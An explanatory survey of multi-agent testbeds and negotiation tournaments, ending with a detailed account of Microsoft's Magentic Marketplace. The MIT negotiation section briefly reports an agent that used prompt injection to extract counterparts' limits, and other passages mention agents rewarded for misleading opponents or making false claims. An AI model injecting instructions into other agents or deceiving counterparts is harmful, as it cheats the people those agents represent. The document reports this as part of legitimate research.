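# Shared sandboxes and simulated marketplaces for AI agents from different developers

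## What a shared agent testbed is

A shared agent testbed is an environment in which software agents from different developers interact while researchers record what happens and, where possible, control it. An agent here is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as searching a catalogue, writing to a shop, comparing the replies and paying. Companies already offer agents that shop for customers and agents that answer for businesses, and the two kinds have started to deal with each other. A live market is a poor place to find out how these interactions go wrong, so researchers have built simulated marketplaces, tournaments, and "villages" in which several models share one environment for a long time.

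A shared agent testbed has to capture exchanges such as a lunch order. Suppose a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas for about $11, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent runs on one company's model and the restaurant's agent on another's. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) generated requests like this for a simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace*. In that market, the customer's agent first searches a directory, which returns only names and short descriptions. It then asks promising restaurants about the menu and seating. A restaurant's agent replies and sends a proposal with items, quantities and a price, and the customer's agent either pays or keeps looking.

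Each agent starts with part of the facts. The customer's agent has the request and a rough idea of usual prices, but it cannot tell which restaurant can fill the order or what that restaurant will charge. The restaurant's agent has the menu and the list of amenities, but no information about the customer's budget or tastes. The agents share some of this in conversation, but neither side gains by revealing its reservation price, which is the most the customer would pay (say, $20) or the least the restaurant would accept (say, $8). The restaurant's agent could also promise live music that the restaurant does not have.

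The customer and the restaurant are the principals, the people or businesses the agents act for, and each agent is the other's counterpart. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and memory that turns a model into an agent that can place an order. Two agents on the same model can behave differently if only one scaffold includes an instruction to collect five offers before paying.

Testing the customer's agent alone on a fixed set of web pages can show whether it finds the flautas, but not whether it reveals the customer's budget when a seller asks, because the test includes no seller. Testing the restaurant's agent with scripted customers has the same limitation. The price the two agents settle on also depends on both of them and on which other restaurants answered.

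Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, measured a related gap. They scored seven models on 500 factual questions, then let ten simulated users choose among the models and gradually shift towards those that had answered them correctly. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored almost the same in the isolated test, 27.7 and 27.6. In a market of six models, on the same questions, Llama drew 14.4% of the traffic and DeepSeek 21.0%. Timing also mattered. In the second half of the simulation, with all seven models present, the top scorer, Qwen3, took 57.8% of the traffic if it had been there from the start and 36.0% if it had only just arrived. The market was tiny, and the experiment didn't test negotiation because the models never talked to each other. But it shows that rivals and history can change a result that would appear in an isolated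 test as a fixed property of the model.

### Agents on both sides of a market

A two-sided market is a platform where buyers and sellers find each other, such as Amazon or Expedia. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) argue that agents on both sides change such a market much more than agents on only one side. Several of these Microsoft researchers later built Magentic Marketplace.

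They first argue that an agent on only one side of a transaction is limited. A shopping agent that uses websites the way a person does can request only what the web forms allow. For example, a caterer with highly customisable menus often has just a basic contact form, and a human follows up on anything unusual. Agents on the business side, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, respond only to human visitors and give other agents no way to connect. When both the customer and the caterer have agents, the customer can ask for anything the caterer can supply, with almost no effort.

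When communication takes less effort, switching providers becomes easier. Rothschild and his co-authors describe a woman who hesitates to change her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again. An agent that already holds her records spares her most of that work. Platforms earn part of their fees by standardising how buyers and sellers deal with each other. If agents can manage without that standardisation, buyers and sellers depend less on the platforms, which then have to compete harder.

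Rothschild and colleagues concede that platforms also help people find sellers, vouch for those sellers and settle disputes, and that agents do not make these services worthless. The paper also distinguishes *unscripted* communication, in which agents can discuss anything in ordinary language, from *unrestricted* communication, in which they may approach any other agent. The first is a technical matter, while the second depends on who owns the agents and what the owners permit. A company could give away excellent assistants but let them deal only with sellers inside its own "walled garden". It might screen out frauds there and compensate customers for an agent's mistakes, but it would also gain a good deal of market power.

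The paper's alternative is an open "web of agents", in which any agent can join and trade with any other. This is one form of an open ecosystem, which agents from many developers and operators can enter without one party controlling them all. The paper's argument is based on how today's platforms work, and it contains no experiment. Magentic Marketplace, which deliberately lets every agent contact every other, is a first attempt at such an experiment, though the researchers still own the central server.

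### How agents from different makers connect

For the lunch order to happen outside a laboratory, the two agents need a common way to talk and to pay. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, in April 2025. The restaurant's agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The customer's agent reads the card and opens a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to its tools, so the restaurant's agent might use it to check what the kitchen has in stock. The A2A documentation distinguishes the two standards by whether an agent is connecting to a tool or to another agent. A tool takes a structured input and returns a fairly predictable output, often in a single exchange, while another agent can ask questions back, negotiate, and keep a long task open.

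Payment is harder, because card systems are designed for a person to click "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with cryptographically signed records called "mandates". An open mandate sets out the customer's constraints, such as a budget, before the agent has chosen a purchase. A closed mandate authorises one specific order for one specific amount. The restaurant receives the mandate for the order, and the card networks and payment processors receive the mandate for the payment. Together, these mandates form a record that can be used to settle disputes. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group on payments.

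A2A and MCP have been adopted quickly. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, and the July release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. Neither figure counts deals between agents from different companies. Some live uses are also less open than "interoperability" suggests. Huawei, for example, uses A2A to let its phone assistant Celia hand tasks to agents inside apps, on an operating system that Huawei runs.

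The standards also don't govern how agents behave. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, A2A has supported signed agent cards, which let a customer's agent verify who published a card, but not whether the card's claims are true, such as that the restaurant has live music.

### Who makes the agents and who supplies them

"Agents from many developers" is ambiguous because each agent can involve up to three parties. The developer trains the model, the builder writes the scaffold around it, and the operator runs the finished agent for some purpose, as when a restaurant uses one to take orders. One company can fill all three roles. Usage also varies. In the AP2 documentation's question about whether "the agent's developer" should be responsible for a bad purchase, "developer" seems to mean the builder.

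Rothschild and his co-authors report that in March 2025 Meta began offering businesses free service agents for their Facebook and Instagram pages. If a thousand restaurants switch one on, the market gains a thousand operators but only one builder, and probably only one developer if Meta uses its own models. The number of operators is therefore a poor measure of how varied the agents are. A weakness in the model affects all thousand restaurants, as well as every other builder's product that uses the same model. A careless prompt in the scaffold affects only Meta's agents, and an instruction never to sell flautas below $10 affects only the restaurant that wrote it.

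Testbeds differ in which of these parties they let in. Most commonly, researchers supply all the participants in a simulation themselves. Bansal and colleagues created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with synthetic requests and menus. According to Microsoft's guide to the software, a database stores every action for later analysis. The team could run each experiment five times and change one condition while holding the rest fixed, which no live market permits. The drawback of that control is that one team wrote all the scaffolds, however many models the simulation includes.

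In a tournament, outside teams of builders submit agents, and the organisers set the rules and play the entries against each other. The scaffolds differ in ways that no single research group would have thought of, and each team has a motive to win, as a firm would. But entrants tune their agents to the scoring rule, which may reward things that a real customer would not care about. If most teams pick the same popular model, a tournament with fifty builders may include models from only two or three developers.

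The remaining design is a persistent environment, where several agents interact over time and keep their memories. The best-known case is AI Village, in which models from several companies work in a shared group chat. *Emergence World* (2026) is more controlled. It places ten agents in a simulated world of more than 40 locations for 15 days of simulated time, with explicit rules against theft, violence, deception and hoarding. Agents can form habits and hold grudges over a run of this length, whereas a single purchase is too short for that. But long runs are expensive, so there are few of them. *Emergence World* compares five worlds, one for each condition, so it is hard to know how much two worlds would have differed by chance alone.

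### How far the models mix

Who supplies the agents does not determine how many models are used in a run. All the agents may run on the same model, or two agents on different models may interact, such as a buyer agent on one company's model and a seller agent on another's. A larger group may also use several models, which makes it a mixed population. An open ecosystem will almost certainly be a mixed population, but most of the evidence comes from simpler setups.

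Many studies that list several models never have them interact. The researchers run the whole simulation on one model, run it again on the next, and compare the results. Four of the five worlds in *Emergence World* work this way, and only the fifth mixes the models. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of how groups of agents generate research ideas, also used one model for all the agents in each of its original conditions. The study later put DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in one group to check whether its findings merely reflected the limits of a single model playing several characters. Separate runs show how an agent behaves among copies of itself, but a seller agent that reaches fair prices with its copies may do much worse, or much better, against an agent running a different model.

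Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, observe that most research on the behaviour of agent groups uses one model throughout. This leaves out the effects of differences between models, which their own experiment measured. They simulated a social network whose agents ran on different models, and rotated the models among the same set of personalities. With two models in the network, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received. That share rose to 15.6% with three models and 31.7% with four, while the share explained by personality fell from 8.6% to 5.6%.

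Some of that rise may come from how the runs were set up. The networks grew from 20 agents to 40 as the researchers added models. Every four-model run also included both the model that drew the most comments and the one that drew the fewest, while most two-model runs included at most one of them. Still, a network running on a single model could not have shown any such effect, whatever its size.

Mixing different models does not guarantee variety. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents review code, screen résumés and referee scientific papers, and found that the agents' scores converged over successive rounds. Groups that combined different models had the same problems, because models from different families often overlooked the same things. This suggests that agents from different companies may share errors. But the agents in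 the study were cooperating and had no reason to hide anything from each other, so the result does not show how agents behave when one is trying to gain an advantage over another.

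## Tournaments between agents built by different teams

Tournaments are the oldest way to test agents from many builders. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two around 1980, and organisers of current contests still cite him as their model.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. In Axelrod's version, each pair of programs played many rounds, so a program could respond to its opponent's earlier choices.

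Fourteen programs entered Axelrod's first tournament. Each one played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of research on such games, a match lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod repeated the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and called for new entries, and Tit for Tat won again in a second tournament of 63 programs. This time the builders did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect at the very end.

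Axelrod concluded that Tit for Tat succeeded because it was never the first to defect, punished defection at once, forgave quickly, didn't try to outscore its opponent, and was easy to understand. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, but it won overall by drawing or narrowly losing many matches in which both sides scored well.

### Why the winner depends on the field

A program's total score comes from its matches with the other entrants, so it can change when the entrants change. Suppose three programs play ten-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs, and each also plays a copy of itself. When Tit for Tat plays a program that always defects, Tit for Tat gets 0 points in the first round and the defector gets 5. Both get 1 point in each of the other nine rounds.

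| Program | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect | Against Always Cooperate | Total | Total if a second Tit for Tat enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 99 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 10 | 50 | **74** | 88 |
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Always Defect wins the first contest because it scores 50 points against Always Cooperate. If another team then enters a second copy of Tit for Tat, Always Defect drops to last place, even though the original three programs and the results of their matches are unchanged. A benchmark in which every agent faces the same fixed counterpart avoids this problem, but it measures only how well an agent does against that counterpart.

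The same thing happens with real entries. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for the 63 programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs. A related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which tries to break out of long cycles of retaliation, won another 31%. Because some programs make random choices, Axelrod could have had a different winner with the same entrants.

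Knight and his co-authors then added strategies that other people had written or trained since. With one to four newcomers, Tit for Tat still won 61% to 85% of the contests, depending on how many joined. But when all 209 newcomers joined, it fell out of the top 16. Eleven of those 16 places went to strategies trained by machine learning, and the leading strategies cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker ones. Tit for Tat also lost its lead when each move had a 1% chance of flipping, since one mistaken defection can set off a chain of retaliation.

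The original field suited Tit for Tat unusually well, which helped it win a second time. Programs cooperated on about 75% of moves, partly because many builders had read about Tit for Tat's win in the first tournament and designed their entries to get along with it.

### Rival bidders in one market

Axelrod's programs played two at a time, and a match between two of them had no effect on a match between two others. The Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, put rival teams' programs into one simulated market, where each agent's bids could raise prices for the others.

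Eight agents play each game. Each is a travel agent with eight clients, who want to travel within the same five-day period and have random preferences about dates, hotels and entertainment. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011), which describes an entry in the second competition, reports that each game lasts 12 minutes and has 28 auctions. Flight prices follow a random process. Entertainment tickets start randomly distributed among the agents, who can trade them with each other.

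Hotel rooms are the main source of competition. Each of two hotels has 16 rooms a night. *RoxyBot-06* (2014) explains that the 16 highest bidders get them and all pay the 16th-highest bid. One hotel auction closes each minute, in random order, and agents cannot resell rooms. At the end, the server assigns each agent's purchases to its clients in the best possible way. According to *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (2011), the agent's score is the total value of those trips to the clients minus what the agent spent.

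The eight agents have 64 clients between them, but only 32 rooms are available each night. An agent that wins a room for Monday and then loses Tuesday's auction may have paid for a trip that its client cannot take. Agents therefore have to predict closing prices, which depend on how the other seven agents bid.

Teams dealt with the risk of high hotel prices in different ways. The agent in *ATTac-2000* (2011) tracked closing prices from game to game and avoided hotels that had become expensive. Two rival agents always spread their clients across the hotels. Spreading still works if every agent does it, whereas agents that all avoided the last game's expensive hotel would crowd into the other one. But when prices stay low, spreading puts some clients in a worse hotel unnecessarily, while ATTac-2000 would respond to the low prices by booking the best trips. The better strategy therefore depended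 on how hard the other entrants were bidding for the same rooms.

### Contests in ordinary language

Programs in these older contests could only cooperate, defect or bid, while language-model agents can also persuade, promise and bluff. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference in which 25 teams submitted final agents.

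The contest ran on Concordia, an open-source simulator that works much like a tabletop role-playing game. An agent reads a description of its character's surroundings and writes what the character tries to do. Another language model, the "game master", decides what happens and describes the result. In a haggling scenario, one agent played a merchant named Maeve who was selling bruised apples. She said she had paid two coins for each, asked for one and a half, and later came down to one and a quarter.

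Haggling is a mixed-motive situation because both merchants gain from a sale but want different prices. The other four types of scenario had a similar tension. Workers decided whether to strike for higher wages or go to work and earn that day's pay. Friends with different favourite pubs tried to end up in the same one. Village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

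Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final ones had new settings and unfamiliar characters. The organisers tested each agent in two modes. In "visitor" mode, the submitted agent controlled a minority of the characters and the organisers' own agents controlled the rest, so it had to work out how the group behaved and fit in. In "resident" mode, copies of the submitted agent were the majority, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. The organisers wrote some of their agents to be naively generous, some to be stubborn, and some to cooperate only with agents that cooperated in return.

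An agent's score depended on how well its own characters did, and in these scenarios they could do well only by finding gains for both sides. The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best. They ranked the agents with Elo ratings, as in chess, because raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable.

The agents did not generalise well. Their average score was 0.426, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests the participants had tuned them to those scenarios without making them better at cooperating in general.

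The ranking also changed when the set of competitors changed. After the first round, the five best submissions and the baseline played against each other. MegaMind, which had come first, now had the lowest Elo rating of the six, and cgcal, which had come fourth, won. Three other scoring methods ranked MegaMind fourth, but all of them ranked cgcal first. Only 24 Elo points had separated the two agents in the first round, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Their strategies also differed. MegaMind chose a personality to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground but still pursued its own profit. Smith and colleagues did not test whether this difference caused the reversal.

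All 25 teams used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and submitted only the scaffold around it. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage, but it also meant that the contest could not show how agents built on different companies' models treat each other. Current models are far stronger, so the low average is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The ranking of scaffolds may not hold for stronger models either. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, found that a scaffold helped weaker models a great deal but helped the strongest ones much less.

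### Warm and dominant negotiators

A competition led by researchers at MIT applied Axelrod's format to bargaining. Participants only had to write a prompt, and the organisers ran every prompt on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 253 people took part and that every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, the published version of the study has a total of more than 180,000.

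In the final round, the agents negotiated an apartment lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The chair sale was only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. The organisers measured how much value an agent won for itself, how much the two sides created together, and how quickly they agreed. They also had each agent fill in a questionnaire, designed for human negotiators, about its experience with the other side.

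The researchers used another language model to rate how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often, and they earned more points overall in the negotiations with several issues. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than colder ones, and dominant agents claimed more. For example, if a warm agent closed nine deals out of ten at 40 points each, it would average 36 points per negotiation, while a colder agent that closed six out of ten at 50 points each would average 30.

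Participants chose how warm to make their prompts, so the warm prompts may also have differed in other ways that affected the results. Every negotiation used GPT-4o-mini on both sides, so the benefit of warmth could be partly a quirk of that model. A smaller experiment with human counterparts gives some reassurance, because people's ratings of the agents correlated with other agents' ratings (r = 0.54). However, those ratings measured the counterparts' satisfaction, not whether they agreed to a deal. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so agents could not build a reputation as Axelrod's programs could within a match.

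The ranking depended on the scoring rule and on which agents entered. One of the agents best at winning value for itself used prompt injection (text that another agent takes for an instruction) to make its counterparts reveal their limits. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall position. Someone buying a used chair from a stranger might still prefer that agent. The top scorer in the negotiations over several issues did well on both measures. Its prompt told it to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and to keep that reasoning hidden.

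### Tournaments in 2026

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. In the 2025 edition, agents had to negotiate several deals or manage simultaneous negotiations in a simulated supply chain, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. In 2026, ANAC's Automated Negotiation League rewarded agents both for the agreement they reached and for how well they misled their opponent (ANAC, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)*, 2026). A person represented by such an agent would benefit from the deception only if it led to a better deal. One tournament in this league included 25,600 negotiations, according to ANAC's standings (2026).

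The GLEE Competition (2026), which ran in August, let people and agents compete in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. The organisers' own models appeared on the leaderboard as unranked reference points.

Even a large contest can reward skill at the contest rather than at negotiation. In earlier ANAC games, each side had a fixed list of issues and a private score for every outcome. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dave de Jonge on MiCRO, a strategy that learns nothing and does not model its opponent. MiCRO beat the strongest entries from four editions by exploiting regularities in how the organisers had built the games.

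De Avila-Armenta and colleagues built all the entries in their tournament themselves. Nine negotiating programs played both shippers, who need freight moved, and carriers, who move it. Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier. A matching procedure then paired them based on the agreed prices, with shippers preferring the lowest and carriers the highest. A carrier could therefore negotiate a high price and still end up with no load. To vary the field, the researchers ran the market with nine programs on each side, and then with only seven on one side, rotating which two they left out.

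No program led in every condition. One that had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations, without rivals, beat all eight others as a carrier when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, it found a match in 16% of markets, down from 62%.

The researchers also entered nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs by a statistically significant margin, and won none by a significant margin. These were fairly small or older open models. One of the larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 70B, found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU computer. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead was too small to rule out chance.

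## How a simulated two-sided marketplace works

In the freight tournament, shippers and carriers negotiated only over price, and a matching procedure then determined who traded with whom. In Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft released as open-source software in October 2025, the customers' agents choose the sellers themselves. This is closer to real shopping, but a bad purchase can then have several causes, such as a poor search, a question the agent didn't ask, or a hasty choice. Bansal and colleagues therefore compared markets that gave the agents different amounts of help, to find out which steps led to bad purchases.

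### The server and its five actions

All the agents connect to one central server, which keeps the directory of businesses, passes on messages and records payments. Each agent is a separate program that sends requests to the server over the web, much as a shopping app does. The programs can work differently inside as long as they send requests in the same format, so a few hand-written rules could run one restaurant and a language model could run another.

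The server accepts requests at three addresses, called endpoints. An agent joins the market through *register*, where it gives its name and a description of its service and gets back a token that identifies it from then on. At *protocol*, it can fetch a list of the actions the market currently allows. It carries out all of those actions through *action*. Bansal and his co-authors kept the number of endpoints small so that they could add new actions, such as refunds or reviews, without rewriting the existing agents.

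There are five actions so far:

| Action | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Customers' agents | Sends a query and gets back the names and descriptions of businesses |
| Send text | Both sides | Sends a message in ordinary language |
| Send proposal | Businesses' agents | Offers particular items and quantities at a price |
| Pay | Customers' agents | Accepts one proposal, identified by its number |
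| Receive | Both sides | Fetches any messages and proposals that have arrived |

The customer's agent always starts the conversation, because a restaurant's agent can't search for customers. The customer's agent can negotiate by text, but only the restaurant's agent can make a formal offer. The researchers divided the actions this way because customers usually start the search on today's platforms, and they suggest that a later version could let businesses look for customers too.

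### One order from search to payment

Alice Babel is the synthetic customer who wants the flautas. Her agent searches for the dish, and the server returns a page of up to ten restaurants.

The description of Casa Sabor Mexicano, one of the synthetic restaurants, lists modern Mexican and Tex-Mex food, creative cocktails and a lively, welcoming space. The restaurant also has the live music Alice wants, but the description doesn't mention it, so her agent can find out only by asking.

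Suppose the customer's agent writes to Casa Sabor and two other restaurants. The server holds each message until the restaurant's agent fetches it with *receive*. That agent looks up the menu and amenities in the restaurant's own records and replies. It may also add a proposal, such as one plate of flautas for $10.50.

When Alice's agent next uses *receive*, it may find three proposals, one or none, depending on how quickly the restaurants' agents answered. It can then pay, ask another question, search again or wait. The protocol doesn't require it to wait for the slower restaurants, and in a separate experiment most agents didn't. To buy, the agent sends a payment with the number of the proposal it is accepting, and the server records the sale and returns a transaction number.

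### How the customers and businesses are made

Bansal and colleagues made one set of synthetic data for Mexican restaurants and another for home-improvement contractors, in two sizes. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The process starts with a list of dishes. Each dish has an average price and a typical spread around it, so its price varies between restaurants. Customers may ask for some of the dishes, and the rest are "distractors" that only fill out the menus. Each customer's requirements are one to three dishes from the first group and one or two amenities. A language model then writes these requirements as a request in ordinary English.

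The researchers then built a few restaurants for each customer. Each restaurant starts with all the dishes the customer wants, and the software adds distractors and draws random prices. Only some of the restaurants get all the amenities the customer needs. A language model writes the restaurants' names and descriptions.

Both market sizes have three businesses per customer. The researchers made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's, so a restaurant built for one customer can't supply everything another wants unless its distractors, which come from a separate group, happen to include the missing dishes. Alice therefore has only three restaurants with the right menu, whether the market has 99 restaurants or 300, and perhaps one or two of those also have outdoor seating and live music. The larger market only gives her more restaurants to rule out.

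It also means that customers hardly compete with each other. In Magentic Marketplace, another customer's agent has no reason to buy from Alice's three restaurants, since none of them can fill its order. The 100 customers share a directory but otherwise shop almost separately, and each restaurant has at most two serious rivals for its one suitable customer. In the Trading Agent Competition, by contrast, a travel agent that bid high for a hotel room raised the price for its rivals.

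### Which model runs which side

Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. They also tested three smaller open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b. Each model ran in a simple scaffold, alternating between reasoning about its situation and taking an action. The team ran each experiment five times and reported the average and spread of the results. The runs appear to have used the same customers and menus each time, so the spread measures how much the agents' behaviour varied, but not how much the results would change with a different set of restaurants.

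The paper labels each result with a single model but doesn't specify which model ran the businesses' agents. A chart caption refers only to markets "run with different LLMs". The most natural reading is that one model ran both sides of each market, but the researchers may also have used the same model for the businesses in every market and changed only the customers' model.

If GPT-4o ran both sides, its customers may have done badly partly because its restaurants answered vaguely or quoted high prices. If one model ran the businesses throughout, the differences between scores come from the customers' agents, but may not hold against businesses run by another model. In either case, the results don't show how a customer's agent running on Claude would do with restaurants running on a mix of Gemini, GPT and Qwen, although the server would allow that experiment.

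### What counts as a good purchase

The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer needs, and 0 otherwise. Value is what a fitting order is worth to the customer in dollars, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose the items cost $20 in total on average, so a fitting order is worth $40. If the agent buys one for $18, the utility is 40 × 1 − 18 = 22. If it pays $15 for the same food at a restaurant without live music, the utility is 40 × 0 − 15 = −15, which is worse than the 0 from buying nothing.

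Consumer welfare is the total utility of completed purchases. It doesn't include the businesses' earnings. If a restaurant's agent persuades a customer to pay $25 instead of $18, consumer welfare falls by 7, even though the restaurant gains the same amount.

Doubling the average price means that a customer who pays the average gains exactly as much as the restaurant takes in. It also makes a suitable order much more important than a cheap one. In the example, getting the right order instead of the wrong one is worth $40, while saving $4 on a suitable order is worth only $4. The welfare score therefore mostly reflects how many customers got what they needed, and an agent that accepts the first suitable offer without comparing others can still score well. *PriceBench* (2026), a study of agents that make bookings, makes the related criticism that Magentic Marketplace and several older tests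 don't isolate which option an agent prefers among those that meet the customer's requirements.

The all-or-nothing rule is also stricter than most customers would be. Many would give up live music to save $3, and hardly any would consider the meal worthless without it. In a blog post about the project, Bansal and colleagues call the set-up a starting point and encourage others to add more nuanced requests and measures.

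### Welfare with perfect and ordinary search

The researchers compared the welfare total with what four simple rules would achieve. Each rule picks a restaurant directly from the data, without any conversation, and each uses a different amount of information. Suppose three restaurants have the right menu for the customer in the example. The first charges $15 but has no live music. The other two have everything the customer wants and charge $18 and $23.

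| Rule | What it picks | Utility in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random, menus only | Any of the three | 8 on average |
| Cheapest, menus and prices | The $15 restaurant | −15 |
| Random, menus and amenities | The $18 or the $23 restaurant | 19.5 on average |
| Optimal | The $18 restaurant | 22 |

For this customer, the cheapest restaurant happens to be the unsuitable one. When the cheapest restaurant has the right amenities, the second rule does as well as the optimal one. Still, the example shows why knowing about amenities is usually worth more than knowing about prices.

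The researchers then ran the market with agents under two kinds of search. Under "perfect search", each customer's agent received the three best-matching restaurants at the start and only had to ask about the details and choose. Under "lexical search", which matches words, the agent wrote its own query and got lists of ten restaurants at a time, many of them unsuitable. Comparing customer welfare under the two shows how much customers lose because their agents have trouble finding the right restaurants.

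Bansal and colleagues report that, with lexical search, the agents on all six larger commercial models did better than the first two rules. To do this, the agents must have learned about amenities by asking, since the search results didn't reliably include them. The researchers don't report that the agents also beat the third rule, which has access to every restaurant's amenities from the start.

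With perfect search, the best agents came close to the optimum and beat the third rule. That rule gives every customer a suitable restaurant, so the agents could only beat it by also getting lower prices. This is good evidence that conversations between agents can supply information that a directory leaves out. However, perfect search had already narrowed 300 restaurants to three, which was the hardest part of the task.

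Microsoft's accounts differ on which models did best. In the paper, the researchers name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as coming very close to the optimum with perfect search. In its blog post, Microsoft names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the two Claude models, and reports near-optimal results for GPT-5 under realistic search conditions. On the project's web page, however, Bansal and colleagues link near-optimal results to perfect search. Only GPT-4.1 is near the top in both the paper and the blog post, so the exact order of the leading models is uncertain.

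The smaller models varied more. GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search, and Qwen3-4b came close to GPT-4o in the contractor market. But the open models lost a lot of welfare when they had to do their own searching. Qwen3-14b did badly everywhere. The researchers read through seven of its trials and found that it sometimes stopped before paying, bought things for no clear reason, or criticised a mistake while making it. They concede that their prompts may have suited it poorly. Qwen3-4b is much smaller but more recent, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

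### Why more search results led to worse purchases

When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell for all five models they tested. More results should have helped the agents find better deals, because an agent can read a hundred restaurant descriptions in seconds.

The table combines the paper's percentages for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with approximate figures from the blog post by Bansal and colleagues. The optimum was about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

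| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about 8% | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about 21% | over 110 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% | 10–15 |

The welfare figures are rounded, so GPT-4o's don't exactly match its percentage. For GPT-5 with 100 results, the blog post's text gives 1,400, but its chart description gives about 1,100, which fits the paper's 44%.

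Claude Sonnet 4's fall of 1,200 amounts to $12 for each of the 100 customers. If every order were like the $18 one in the earlier example, this would mean about 30 more customers paid for the wrong order, or about 55 more ended up with nothing. The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5 fell from first with three results to fourth with 100, while GPT-4o rose from last to second.

Most of the models didn't explore more options when given a longer list of restaurants. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent 5 to 10 messages per customer however many restaurants the search returned, and some may have been follow-up questions to the same restaurant. Only Gemini contacted restaurants in proportion to the length of the list. GPT-5 sent more messages as the list grew, but levelled off at about 40.

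Bansal and colleagues suggest how a longer list could lead to worse purchases. An agent with more results starts more conversations with restaurants that can't fill the order. These conversations take up space in its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) and make it more likely that the first proposals to arrive are poor. If the agent tends to accept early proposals, it then buys the wrong meal. The researchers call this a hypothesis and add that the effect may come partly from their own design choices and might not occur in every market of this kind.

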